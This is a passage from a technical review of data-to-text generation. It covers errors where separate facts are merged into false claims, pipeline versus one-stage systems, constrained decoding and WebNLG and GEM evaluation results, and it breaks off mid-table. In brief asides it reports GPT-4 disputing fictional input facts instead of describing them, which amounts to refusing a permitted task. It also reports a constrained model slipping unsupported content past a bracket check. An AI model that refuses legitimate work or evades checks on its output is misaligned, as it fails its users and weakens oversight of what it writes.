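*Mind the Labels* (2022) replaced the pipeline's hand-written templates with a BART-base model fine-tuned to describe single triples. On WebNLG, BLEU rose by about 2 points, but omissions and hallucinations became slightly more frequent. The pipeline therefore does not depend entirely on manual work, but a learned model can misread a label in a way that a person would not. One version, trained on WebNLG, received a triple linking the General Motors Epsilon platform to the Cadillac XTS by the predicate "vehicle". It wrote "General Motors Epsilon is a vehicle similar to the Cadillac XTS", although the Epsilon is the platform on which the car is built. Later stages have no access to the triple, so they would pass the mistake on.

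The one-stage version is also an unusual proxy for an end-to-end system. It does not take triples as input, was trained on Wikipedia rather than descriptions of data, and must order a deliberately shuffled list. An ordinary end-to-end model is trained on the benchmark's own texts. The strongest such system in Kasner and Dušek's comparison, a pretrained model fine-tuned on WebNLG, scored 66 on BLEU, far above any version of the pipeline, but they report no error counts for it.

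The restaurant data allows a comparison with an ordinary end-to-end system, TGen. The NLI check found hallucination in 8.3% of TGen's outputs, against 0.1% for the two-stage and three-stage versions. The one-stage version scored 12.2% with the full corpus and 5.0% with the filtered one, on either side of TGen's rate. It is therefore a fairer stand-in for an end-to-end system than its design suggests, at least on this dataset and by this check. The slot-error script, which raised many false alarms on these pipelines, found added facts in 4.3% of TGen's texts and 3.3% of those from the one-stage version with the full corpus.

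## Why separate facts get merged into false ones

In Kasner and Dušek's comparison, ordering the facts removed most of the hallucinations and repetitions but did not reduce incorrect fact merging, in which a sentence combines true facts into a false claim. The table gives the number of incorrect merges they counted in 100 outputs from each version of their system.

| Training corpus | Stages | WebNLG | Restaurants |
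|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| Full | 2 | 36 | 1 |
| Full | 3 | 39 | 1 |
| Filtered | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| Filtered | 2 | 32 | 0 |
| Filtered | 3 | 37 | 0 |

On WebNLG, merges made up 76 of the 88 factual errors in the three-stage outputs. Across both training corpora, there were 67 merges with one stage, 68 with two and 76 with three, in 200 outputs each. With the full corpus alone, the count rose from 27 to 39 as the number of stages increased, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. With the filtered corpus, the one-stage version had the most merges. The restaurant data had 4 merges in 600 outputs, compared with 211 in 600 on WebNLG.

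### Chains and shared subjects

The structure of the data probably explains most of this gap. Every restaurant fact has the restaurant as its subject, and most of the objects are plain attributes, such as "cheap" or "average", that have no properties of their own, so even a loosely built sentence tends to be true. For example, "a restaurant serving Chinese food near All Bar One" is true whether "near All Bar One" describes the food or the restaurant, because both are in the same place.

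WebNLG facts often form chains, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. One input can describe several people and places, and a sentence can attach a fact to the wrong one. Input length does not explain the gap between WebNLG and the restaurant data, because restaurant inputs are longer on average. The number of predicates could also contribute, since WebNLG has 354 and the restaurant data has eight. Kasner and Dušek did not compare chained and unchained inputs within WebNLG, which would have isolated the effect of chaining.

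Formally, an incorrect merge starts from two input triples, t₁ and t₂, that have an entity in common. The text turns them into a third statement, t₃ = (a; r; b), such that

- a and b both occur in t₁ or t₂, and
- the input X does not entail t₃.

Because of the first condition, a merge never introduces a new name or number. A merge also needs two triples, so misreading a single triple, for instance by saying that a novel wrote its author, is a different error. The table applies the definition to Kasner and Dušek's examples.

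| Facts in the data | Relation in the text |
|---|---|
| (X; birthplace; Y), (X; occupation; Z) | (X; workplace; Y) |
| (Alfa Romeo 164; assembly; Italy), (Italy; capital; Rome) | (Alfa Romeo 164; assembly; Rome) |
| (Akron, Ohio; country; United States), (United States; language; English language) | (Akron, Ohio; language; English language) |
| (Alberto Teisaire; inOfficeWhilePresident; Juan Perón), (Juan Perón; party; Labour Party (Argentina)) | (Alberto Teisaire; party; Labour Party (Argentina)) |

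Merging facts can produce an unsupported claim even when they share a subject, as facts about a restaurant do. If the data gives Brno as the birthplace of an invented Anna Novak and chemist as her occupation, a system might write "Anna Novak worked as a chemist in Brno." But people often work somewhere other than where they were born. Merging facts about the same subject is therefore safe only when they cannot combine into a new claim.

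In four of the six versions, the Alfa Romeo 164, a car, "was assembled in Italy's capital, Rome". The input gave Italy as the place of assembly and Rome as Italy's capital, but a car assembled in a country need not have been assembled in its capital. The reverse inference would have been valid, since a car assembled in Rome is assembled in Italy. Alfa Romeo actually built the 164 at Arese, near Milan. An NLI check can miss the error because both input facts still follow from the false sentence.

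In the last example, the false relation comes from a pronoun. Teisaire held office while Perón was president of Argentina, and the data gives a party only for Perón. The output of every two-stage and three-stage version describes Teisaire's time in office and then adds "He belongs to the Labour Party Argentina." Most readers would take "He" to mean Teisaire, the subject of the text up to that point, though it could also mean Perón, the last man named before this sentence.

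The second condition depends on how much background knowledge a reader may use. The annotation guidelines in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) include an example about Liselotte Grschebina, whose nationality is Israeli. Another triple in the input gives Modern Hebrew as the language of Israel, and the guidelines accept "She speaks modern Hebrew" as a reasonable way to express it. Kasner and Dušek marked an inference of the same form, about English in Akron, as an error. Annotators following the 2023 guidelines would probably have found fewer merges on WebNLG, though they would still have had to reject the Alfa Romeo sentence.

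### Why more stages do not help

Of the ordering, aggregation and compression models, only the compression model, which writes the final text, determines how two facts in the same sentence relate to each other.

The ordering model put the Alfa Romeo's place of assembly first, Italy's capital second and a related car, the Fiat Croma, last. The aggregation model then grouped the first two, so the compression model received "Alfa Romeo 164 was assembled in Italy. Italy's capital is Rome." with no marker between the sentences. It had learned in training to join such sentences and avoid repeating names. A correct result would be "assembled in Italy, whose capital is Rome", but the model merged the two mentions of Italy. The ordering and aggregation models had worked as intended, and the error arose during compression.

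Good ordering may even make merging easier, because it puts facts about the same entity side by side. The one-stage model trained on the full corpus mentioned the Fiat Croma between the assembly and the capital, and got all three facts right. In the Perón example, both one-stage versions put a sentence about the Spanish language before the one about the party. In the party sentence, one then wrote "Perón" and the other "Juan" instead of "He". However, the one-stage versions merged facts about as often overall, so an awkward order doesn't solve the problem.

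Sentence breaks do not prevent merges either. The plan for Akron put the country and the language in separate sentences. The three-stage model trained on the full corpus kept the break but still wrote that "English language is spoken in Akron, Ohio, United States". The version trained on the filtered corpus correctly described the language as spoken in the whole country. The plan for Perón also put the party in its own sentence, but the pronoun in that sentence still produced the error.

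A plan can help more if it records which entity each fact describes. The tree plans of Moryossef and colleagues do this, and their system made fewer than half as many relation errors as an end-to-end model, though some of those errors may not have been merges. The remaining errors show that a neural generator can misstate a relation even when the plan states it correctly.

### Does the training corpus teach it?

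All six versions learned sentence fusion from WikiFluent, the corpus that Kasner and Dušek made from Wikipedia. Training on this corpus could cause false merges in two ways.

One cause is faulty training pairs. Suppose a Wikipedia sentence reads "Anna Novak worked as a chemist in Brno," and the splitting model reduces it to "Anna Novak worked as a chemist" and "Anna Novak was from Brno." A compression model trained on this pair learns to turn an occupation and a place of origin into a place of work.

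If such pairs were the main cause, removing them should reduce merging. Kasner and Dušek meant their NLI filter to remove them. Over the three versions, hallucinations on WebNLG fell from 39 with the full corpus to 15 with the filtered one, but merges rose from 102 to 109. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because NLI models tend to classify plausible false relations as entailed, so the filter may have left in the pairs that cause merging.

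The other possibility is that even correct training pairs teach the model to merge facts wrongly. Two simple sentences split from one Wikipedia sentence are usually closely related. WebNLG inputs often include more loosely connected facts, such as a car and the capital of the country where it was built, which a Wikipedia introduction to the car is unlikely to mention. A model trained on WikiFluent may therefore imply closer links between neighbouring facts than the input data supports. Filtering would not change this, so the explanation is consistent with the counts, but Kasner and Dušek did not test it.

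Other corpora contain many unsupported relations. For three that pair graphs of facts with text, Priyanka and colleagues cite averages of 0.70 unsupported relations per pair in EventNarrative, 0.74 in GraphNarrative and 0.92 in TEKGEN. WikiFluent is probably cleaner, because its input sentences come from the target text itself. Clean data does not prevent false relations, though. Priyanka and colleagues consider the noise in WebNLG's training texts negligible, yet they found errors after fine-tuning T5-large, an older pretrained model, on those texts. It expressed a relation wrongly in 6.8% of its outputs according to one LLM judge and 10.5% according to another. These errors include reversed relations as well as merges, so the figures are not comparable with Kasner and Dušek's counts.

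Models that never saw WikiFluent also make mistakes when they combine facts. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to merge single claims into biographies. With perfect processing, the biographies would have been entirely factual, but they were 94.4% factual when the claims came from one model and 92.7% when they came from another. The researchers traced 5 of 20 faulty examples to the merging step. If that share is typical, merging made about one or two claims in a hundred false. The facts in a biography mostly concern one person, so chains like the Alfa Romeo's were probably rare.

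WikiFluent has therefore not been shown to cause the false merges. A direct test would be to train the same compression model on fusions that people had checked for false relations, then count the false merges it makes on the same inputs.

### Controlling the fusion

Kasner and Dušek suggest explicitly controlling the meaning of each fusion. They cite one study of sentence fusion and two of constrained decoding as possible starting points, but they did not try any of these methods. Neither the fusion study nor the earlier decoding study used WebNLG.

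Ben-David, Keller and colleagues (2020), in *Semantically Driven Sentence Fusion*, studied how to join two related sentences into one coherent text. They started from a model that often chose the wrong connective, such as "because" where the original text had "although". They argue that the usual training loss partly causes these errors. Most words in a fused sentence are copied from the input, so one wrong connective adds little to the total loss, even if it reverses the meaning. The same reasoning applies to merging facts, since "Italy's capital, Rome" and "Italy, whose capital is Rome" differ by very few words.

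They changed the training in two ways. They created extra reference texts by swapping connectives with the same meaning, such as "but" and "however", so that the model would learn the relation and not one particular word. They also gave it two additional tasks, predicting the type of fusion from 12 options and the connective from 71. The total loss is

ℓ_total = ℓ_gen + α ℓ_type + β ℓ_conn

where ℓ_gen is the ordinary loss for the text, the other two terms are the losses for the added tasks, and α and β set their weights.

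The scores are the percentage of outputs that exactly matched one of the accepted references. On Wikipedia text, the score rose from 67.9% to 71.0%. The whole gain came from fusions that depend on how the two sentences relate in meaning, where the score rose from 59.5% to 64.9%. For fusions that combine information about the same entity, for instance with a pronoun or a relative clause, the score barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%. On sports news, the score for these same-entity fusions fell from 82.5% to 80.6%. The Alfa Romeo and Perón errors also involve combining information about entities, so the method as tested is unlikely to prevent them. A version for data-to-text generation would need a different added task, such as predicting which entity each fact describes.

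### Constraining the decoder

Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, limited what the model could write. Their input is a tree with values, such as a temperature or a date, at the lowest level. The next level groups the values that belong in one statement, and labels above that show whether statements simply follow each other, contrast or justify one another. One weather forecast has a low of 43 degrees on Sunday evening and strong winds on Saturday morning. The tree keeps each time with its own weather, and a text that moved the winds to Sunday would merge the facts incorrectly.

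The model writes the text together with brackets that mark which part of the tree each phrase expresses. A program checks the brackets during generation:

- The model can open a bracket only for a part that belongs at that point in the tree and that it has not yet expressed there.
- It can close a bracket only after expressing everything inside that part, although it may mention a repeated value just once.
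- The program discards any candidate text that breaks these rules, which leaves room for others.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that human raters judged correct. The harder subsets consist mainly of inputs that call for a contrast or a justification. The version with hints received a flat list and the number of contrasts, joins and sentences to write.

| Input | Restaurants, all | Restaurants, harder | Weather, all | Weather, harder |
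|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 63.9 | 30.9 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Flat list with hints | 69.0 | 42.3 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Tree | 83.9 | 54.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| Tree with constraints | 85.9 | 66.1 | 91.8 | 93.4 |

Most of the improvement on the full test sets came from the tree. The constraints added 2 points for restaurants and 4 for weather on those sets, and 12 and 7 on the harder subsets. The scores do not count merges separately. Raters compared each output with a reference text and also considered sentence structure and contrast, so an output could fail without stating anything false. The constrained model also produced no valid text for about 1.5% of the weather inputs, and Balakrishnan and colleagues excluded those inputs from every model's scores.

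The program checks only the brackets, so it can miss errors in the words between them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes avoided the check by writing unsupported content without opening a bracket for it. The check could also miss merged facts. Suppose a tree for the Alfa Romeo put Italy under the assembly and Rome under Italy. Both "assembled in Italy, whose capital is Rome" and "assembled in Italy's capital, Rome" fit the order of this tree, though the second wrongly places the assembly in Rome. The check would stop the model from leaving out Italy or using a fact twice, but choosing the right wording would still depend on what the model had learned.

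### Leaving the facts apart

The surest way to avoid merging facts is to keep each one in its own sentence. Printing Kasner and Dušek's template sentences one after another does this, but the text is stiff. On the restaurant data, this method had a BLEU score of 24, against 36 for the three-stage pipeline. On WebNLG, the gap was only about 6 points. By this measure, fusing sentences helps more on the restaurant data, where it is also safer.

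Xu and colleagues measured the effect on fluency more directly. AggGen, their full system, produced 95 fluent texts in a sample of 100, compared with 74 for a version that wrote a separate segment for each fact. On WebNLG's seen domains, BLEU fell from 58.7 to 52.2 with separate segments. This comparison, like the one of error rates, probably exaggerates the difference, because AggGen had not learned to write from ungrouped facts. That version also added far more unsupported content on the restaurant data, so separating the facts does not ensure accuracy if the model that words them is unreliable.

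Templates avoid that problem, but someone has to write one for every predicate. A language model can replace them if its instructions are strict enough. *OMNIA* (2026) reports a test with 500 single triples, which could be true or false. The model changed the meaning of 38 triples when the prompt only asked for a sentence, and of none when the prompt told it to keep each triple as it was, valid or not.

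A paragraph can be false as a whole, even when each fact in it is true of someone, if readers cannot tell whom each fact is about. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that language models writing longer texts mix up details of different entities when a name is ambiguous. Metrics that check facts one at a time overrate such texts. Scores for four widely used open models of the time dropped by more than 10% under a metric designed for ambiguous names.

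A system could therefore merge only facts with the same subject and repeat the full name whenever the subject changes. These rules would have prevented the Alfa Romeo and Perón errors, but not the "worked as Z in Y" error, where both facts are about the same person. They may barely reduce fluency, since crowd workers did not mark down the planned texts of Moryossef and colleagues for repeating full names.

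## Pipelines and one-stage generation with pretrained models

When pipelines beat end-to-end systems in 2019, the networks in both had learned English only from WebNLG. By contrast, developers first train a pretrained model on a large body of ordinary text, with a task that needs no human labels. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, T5 to fill in stretches missing from web pages, and BART to restore passages with gaps and shuffled sentences. Researchers then fine-tune the model on triples and their descriptions or, if it is large enough, give it instructions and a few examples.

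### What pretraining changed

In 2024, Osuji and colleagues tested such models on the corpus from the 2019 comparison, with the same ten seen and five unseen domains. The table gives BLEU scores for models that write the text in one stage.

| One-stage model | Seen domains | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch (2019) | 50.79 | 5.88 |
| GPT-2-large, fine-tuned | 49.19 | 22.96 |
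| BART-large, fine-tuned | 49.85 | 31.25 |
| Flan-T5-large, fine-tuned | 53.05 | 49.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with five examples | 40.50 | 42.55 |

Pretraining made almost no difference on seen domains. On unseen domains, scores collapsed without pretraining, but fell only moderately for GPT-2 and BART and very little for Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both. It scored lower than the other models on seen domains, but this is weak evidence of lower quality, because BLEU rewards matching the phrasing of WebNLG's writers and GPT-4 Turbo had seen only five examples of that phrasing in its prompt.

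The numbered slots in the 2019 pipelines kept a network from writing about a test pilot when the input described a singer. A pretrained model rarely needs this safeguard, because its training text included thousands of names and it can usually infer the meaning of a label like "runwayLength" from ordinary English.

### The WebNLG contest of 2020

Eleven of the 15 teams in the second WebNLG contest built on GPT-2, BART, T5 or a multilingual version of one of them. The organisers, Castro Ferreira and colleagues, had crowd workers judge the English entries on 178 inputs, 87 of them from unseen categories, with three workers per text. Huidrom and colleagues reprint the average ratings, out of 100, for 13 of the entries, and the table shows eight of these. Data coverage is the raters' judgement of whether the text includes all the facts.

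| Entry | Design | Fluency | Data coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RALI | Hand-written templates | 77.8 | 95.2 |
| DANGNT-SGU | Templates extracted from the training texts | 78.6 | 95.3 |
| OSU Neural NLG | T5, one stage | 90.1 | 95.1 |
| bt5 | T5, one stage | 88.7 | 93.8 |
| NILC | BART, one stage | 74.9 | 81.6 |
| FBConvAI | BART with extra pretraining | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| Amazon AI | Ordering model, then T5 | 90.3 | 94.4 |
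| TGen | Ordering model, then T5 | 86.2 | 88.2 |

The TGen in this table is a new system from the Japanese institute AIST, not the 2016 one.

One-stage models did not clearly overtake pipelines in the contest's ratings, though people often remember it that way. The best one-stage entries wrote far more fluently than the templates and covered the data about as well. But Amazon's entry, which Osuji and colleagues call the top competitor, was a pipeline that used a trained planner to order the triples and T5-large to put them into words. The other pipeline, TGen, did clearly worse than the good one-stage entries. The leading neural entries all used a pretrained model, with or without a planner.

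Pretraining did not guarantee high ratings either. NILC fine-tuned the large version of BART on the contest data and came last of the 13 on both ratings. The entries differed in model size, extra training data and much else, so comparing their ratings can't isolate the effect of a planning stage.

### Choosing among candidate texts

A one-stage system can also check its output for faithfulness after generating it. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, describe DataTuner, which pairs a fine-tuned GPT-2 of 345 million parameters with a classifier that judges faithfulness. GPT-2 receives the triples followed by the text, and each token carries a label that marks it as part of a subject, a predicate, an object or the text. The system keeps the five most promising candidates during generation, and the classifier then labels each finished one. Candidates labelled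 "accurate" rank first, ordered by GPT-2's probabilities. If no candidate passes, the system still produces a text, but its label serves as a warning not to trust it.

The classifier needs faulty texts to learn from, and Harkous and colleagues made them by damaging the reference texts automatically:

- For an omission, they deleted the shortest sentence.
- For a repetition, they copied a sentence to another place in the text.
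- For a hallucination, they inserted a sentence from a different text.
- For a wrong value, they replaced a name or number with another one from the same input.

The last kind of damage can resemble incorrect fact merging. In a text about the Alfa Romeo 164, it could replace "Italy" with "Rome" and so wrongly say that the car was assembled in the capital, the mistake Kasner and Dušek's pipeline made. The classifier may therefore have learned to reject some merges, though Harkous and colleagues did not count merges separately.

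They tested four systems on 150 WebNLG inputs. Three crowd workers compared each output with a human reference text and judged whether it conveyed the same facts. The right-hand column shows the share of the whole test set that the classifier labelled accurate.

| System | Accurate, crowd workers | Accurate, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer pipeline of 2019 | 44.0% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 72.0% | 73.6% |
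| With detailed token labels | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| With token labels and classifier | 84.0% | 91.7% |

Most of the improvement over the 2019 pipeline came from GPT-2 alone. That pipeline scored 51.7 on BLEU, close to DataTuner's 52.4, but it produced phrases such as "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif" and sometimes left slots unfilled.

The benefit of the classifier is less certain. Accuracy rose by ten points when measured with the classifier, but this measure is biased because the same classifier had selected the texts. Crowd workers' ratings showed a gain of four points, or six texts in 150, which could be chance. On the cleaned restaurant data the gain was only about one point. There is stronger evidence that the classifier can detect errors. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of texts, its labels matched theirs in 87.5% of the WebNLG cases, compared with 73.3% for an older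 set of hand-written rules.

### One, three or five stages

The 2024 study by Osuji and colleagues comes closest to repeating the 2019 experiment with stronger models. Their five-stage pipeline has the same stages as the original, from ordering to the final hand-written rules. The three-stage version keeps ordering and structuring, then has a prompted model write the text from the grouped triples. The one-stage version generates text directly from the triples. Osuji and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models for each task and prompted the others with five examples. The table gives BLEU over all domains.

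| Model | Five stages | Three stages | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch (2019) | 51.68 | – | 31.88 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 40.58 | – | 51.55 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 18.69 | – | 41.41 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 21.37 | – | 38.03 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 21.69 | 39.37 | 39.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 10.73 | 40.17 | 41.43 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 7.59 | 28.09 | 34.33 |

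Only the network trained from scratch did better with five stages than with one. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by three quarters in the five-stage pipeline and hardly at all in the three-stage one. Osuji and colleagues suspect that errors cascaded through the stages. The three-stage pipeline omits lexicalisation and referring expressions, which work on templates with numbered slots and tagged verbs. This notation is particular to the corpus, so knowing English well is little help in writing it, and the rules applied at the end can't repair a template that departs from the expected format.

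GPT-4 also matched the expected order less often than Flan-T5 did, in 37% of cases compared with 57%. But the study accepted only one order for each input, so many of GPT-4's "wrong" orders were probably fine.

Two of the researchers then rated 100 outputs for fluency and meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which system had written each text. They also had GPT-4o look for errors in 120 texts per system. The last three columns each cover one kind of error and give the share of texts in which GPT-4o found none.

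| System | Meaning | Fluency | No omission | No addition | No wrong entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, five stages | 6.19 | 6.30 | 48% | 73% | 62% |
| Flan-T5, one stage | 6.86 | 6.68 | 86% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three stages | 6.85 | 6.83 | 93% | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, one stage | 6.94 | 6.82 | 97% | 98% | 96% |

The five-stage system was clearly the worst. The two Flan-T5 rows can be compared fairly because they use the same model, but the five-stage and three-stage rows can't, because the model also changes from Flan-T5 to GPT-4.

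The extra stages did not measurably improve GPT-4's output. The difference between the meaning scores, 6.94 and 6.85, is not statistically significant, and GPT-4o found the same small number of additions in both sets of texts. But it found omissions in about eight of the three-stage texts and four of the one-stage texts. If the two systems were equally prone to omissions, a split at least this uneven among twelve cases would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

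The ratings may also be too high to distinguish good systems from one another. GPT-4o flagged an omission in more than half the texts from the five-stage pipeline, yet the researchers gave those texts an average of 6.19 out of 7 for meaning. Either GPT-4o was too strict or the raters were too lenient.

### Agents that check each stage

One remedy for cascading errors is to check each stage of a pipeline before the next begins. *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?* (Osuji, Timoney and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4.1. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, instructs three others, which order the facts, mark the sentence breaks and write the text. Further copies check the result of each step. The ordering check confirms that no fact is missing, and the written text is checked separately for language quality, flow and faithfulness. If a check fails,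 its criticism is added to the next instruction, with at most three attempts per step. A last copy of the model tidies the text.

They compared this system with a single GPT-4.1 prompt containing five examples, and with an older three-stage system from Osuji, Huidrom and colleagues (2024), *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Generation Task*. In the older system, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 orders and structures the input and GPT-4 Turbo writes the text. Three of the researchers rated 100 texts from each source, again blind and on a scale from 1 to 7. Every input had at least two triples.

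| Source | No omission | No addition | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference texts | 6.97 | 6.94 | 6.75 |
| Older three-stage system | 6.39 | 6.98 | 6.95 |
| One GPT-4.1 prompt | 6.97 | 6.98 | 6.94 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 6.98 | 6.97 | 6.96 |

The agents and the single prompt were indistinguishable, but the agents need at least nine model calls per text, not counting the orchestrator's, while the prompt needs one. The older system differed from them only in leaving out more facts, probably because of its planner. Flan-T5 writes a list of predicates, and any predicate missing from that list never reaches GPT-4. The agents' ordering step includes a completeness check that guards against this loss. Checking does seem to fix the omissions that a pipeline introduces, but it gave no advantage over the single prompt, which doesn't have this problem.

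These scores leave little room for any system to look better than another. Three slightly flawed texts and 97 perfect ones would average 6.97. Osuji and colleagues say that WebNLG may be too easy to show the benefits of coordination, and they plan tests with more triples and longer texts.

Leakage is harder to assess. The WebNLG test texts have been public for years, and GPT-4.1 may have seen them in training. Osuji and colleagues argue that this would help the single prompt more than the agents, which must also produce orderings and sentence plans that they can't recall. That is plausible for the planning steps, but the agent that writes the text is the same model working on the same facts, so it could recall a reference text just as easily.

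The choice of raters also affects the scores. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest that included the older three-stage system. Crowd workers rated the system and human texts using the same WebNLG test set, seven-point scale and criteria as the co-authors had. For completeness, the crowd workers gave the human texts 5.14 and the three-stage system 5.42, a difference that was not significant. The co-authors had given them 6.97 and 6.39. The samples differed, but not enough to explain a gap of almost two points for the human texts. The co-authors evidently rated much more leniently than the crowd workers, and the two groups ranked the sources in opposite orders.

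### Splitting the input before writing

The GEM contest has two advantages over WebNLG alone. Half of its test sets come from newly collected Wikidata facts, and each set of facts appears in true, counterfactual and fictional versions, as in Axelsson and Skantze's experiment. A model can't have memorised descriptions of invented people, although it may still have memorised the true facts.

Those altered facts also caused an unexpected problem for one-stage prompting. Before the contest ratings, Osuji and colleagues ran automatic tests using COMET, a learned score of text quality that can work without reference texts. On the fictional English data, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.108 with a single prompt, while their three-stage system scored 0.499. When they read the outputs, they found that GPT-4 often disputed the claims in the data instead of describing them. On counterfactual data, the single prompt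 scored slightly higher than the pipeline, 0.518 against 0.490. The fictional result is the clearest advantage for a pipeline in any of these experiments, but it reflects GPT-4 declining an odd request, which a better prompt might have fixed.

Oliverio, Balestrucci and colleagues (2024), in *DipInfo-UniTo at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, tested planning with a much smaller model. They expected language models to lose accuracy as inputs grow, so they shortened the inputs. A simple program splits the triples into groups of at most three, mostly by subject, and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B writes a text for each group. Mistral, prompted without fine-tuning, then joins the texts and paraphrases the result.

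Their worked example has four altered facts: the football club Trafford has its ground at Estadio Hirschi, the stadium is in Itamarati, the club plays in League One, and the league is in the USA.

The program groups the two facts about Trafford together and puts the stadium's location and the league's country in separate groups. While the model writes about the first group, it can't place the club in the USA, because the fact that mentions the USA isn't in its input. This should prevent some incorrect merges. Such merges can still occur in the joining step, when the model receives all the sentences with an instruction to combine them.

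The table shows the crowd workers' average ratings for the six English entries that covered all the test sets.

| Entry | Design | No omission | No addition | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules, then Mixtral 8x7B with retrieval | 5.89 | 5.66 | 5.98 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Split, write with Mistral 7B, join | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.78 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, one stage | 5.43 | 5.31 | 5.75 |
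| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, one stage | 4.73 | 4.56 | 5.23 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small T5 | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.07 |

Sedoc and colleagues conclude that systems with more resources tend to do better, and SaarLST's first place is consistent with this. DipInfo-UniTo came second overall and tied with SaarLST on additions.

DipInfo-UniTo was significantly better on both omissions and additions than DCU-NLG-PBN, which fine-tuned a model of the same family and size but generated text in one stage. Almost all of the difference came from the Wikidata sets, where DipInfo-UniTo scored 5.72 for additions against 5.24. The two were statistically tied on the WebNLG sets. Splitting generation into stages may therefore still help a small model on facts unlike its training data. The comparison is not controlled, though, because the teams trained their models differently and DipInfo-UniTo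 used only a fifth of the WebNLG corpus for lack of computing power.

### Rules that a language model writes

RDFpyrealb, which uses no neural model, came close to the leading entries on completeness, but crowd workers rated its English the least fluent of the six. Its ratings also dropped on the Wikidata sets, which its rules fit less well. Writing good rules for every new domain is slow. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dusek (2024) had a language model write the rules. The model writes a Python program once, and the program then turns triples into text without the model, on a single processor and in a fraction of the time a neural system takes. A person can read and correct the program.

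On WebNLG, the program's texts scored higher than those the same language model wrote directly, both on BLEU and on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to reference texts. They also contained fewer hallucinations than the texts of a BART model fine-tuned on the same data. The hallucination comparison was with BART, so it doesn't establish that the program is more faithful than the language model that wrote it. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) continues this line of work with several agents that share the programming.

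Such programs shift the risk of error to their rules. A faulty rule is much easier to find because it makes the same mistake every time it applies, whereas a neural system can make a new mistake in any text. A rule that joins two facts wrongly would do so for every input with the same structure until someone noticed.

### Errors marked in the text

Ratings don't clearly distinguish a system that makes many small errors from one that makes a few bad ones. Huidrom and colleagues had 15 annotators mark the words that were wrong in outputs from the 13 entries in the 2020 contest and from two prompted language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The error rates per input triple show which kinds of error each type of system tends to make.

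| Type of system | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (3) | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| Neural, trained for the task (10) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Prompted language models (2) | 0.195 | 0.305 | 0.005 |

The rates look high partly because annotators marked a missing triple's subject, predicate and object separately, so one lost fact counted as three omissions. The two prompted models, which had not learned from WebNLG's references to keep their texts brief, made about 50% more additions than the trained systems. GPT-3.5 made 26 additions in 30 texts and no repetitions.

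The neural systems varied widely around their average. NILC had 86 errors and Huawei's entry had 64, while the other eight averaged 35, close to the rule-based systems' average of 32. OSU Neural NLG, a one-stage neural entry, had the fewest errors of all 15 systems, with 25.

The error counts only partly support Oliverio and colleagues' reason for splitting inputs. Omissions per triple rose from 0.17 for inputs of one triple to 0.30 for inputs of six, then fell to 0.20 for inputs of seven, and additions showed no clear trend. Unfamiliar predicates were a bigger problem. Inputs that contained them had about twice as many omissions per triple as the others (0.30 against 0.14), but only slightly more additions (0.25 against 0.20).

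Six of the contest entries used T5. The two that ordered the triples first, Amazon AI and TGen, had 34 and 36 errors, and the four that did not had 25, 34, 34 and 35. The counts do not suggest that ordering the facts first made T5 more accurate, though differences this small mean little with only 30 texts per system and one annotator per text.

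## Where errors persist in current models

The best prompted models make so few errors on WebNLG that raters can hardly rank the models. But WebNLG's inputs are short, and most comparisons have been in English. Errors are more common in languages with little training text, in descriptions of long records, and in statements that require a calculation.

Three studies from 2026 measured these effects. All three had models write in one stage, so they show where errors remain but not whether planning would remove them. They also used different measures, so any ranking of the conditions is approximate. None tested the strongest proprietary models of 2026 as writers; GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for example, served only as judges. The best current models may therefore do better than the figures below.

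### Short sets of triples

Kochelka and colleagues chose facts that models were unlikely to have memorised. They took questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local topics on Wikipedia and used a language model to turn each question and its answer into one to nine triples. They then made counterfactual and fictional versions, much as Axelsson and Skantze had, for a total of 2,847 inputs, 1,023 of them factual. Nine open-weight models described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, and Kimi K3 scored the texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

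The table gives the average scores by model size. The two large models have over 100 billion parameters, and the three small ones have under about 4 billion.

| Models | English | Same language as the data | Czech for Slovak data, or the reverse | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
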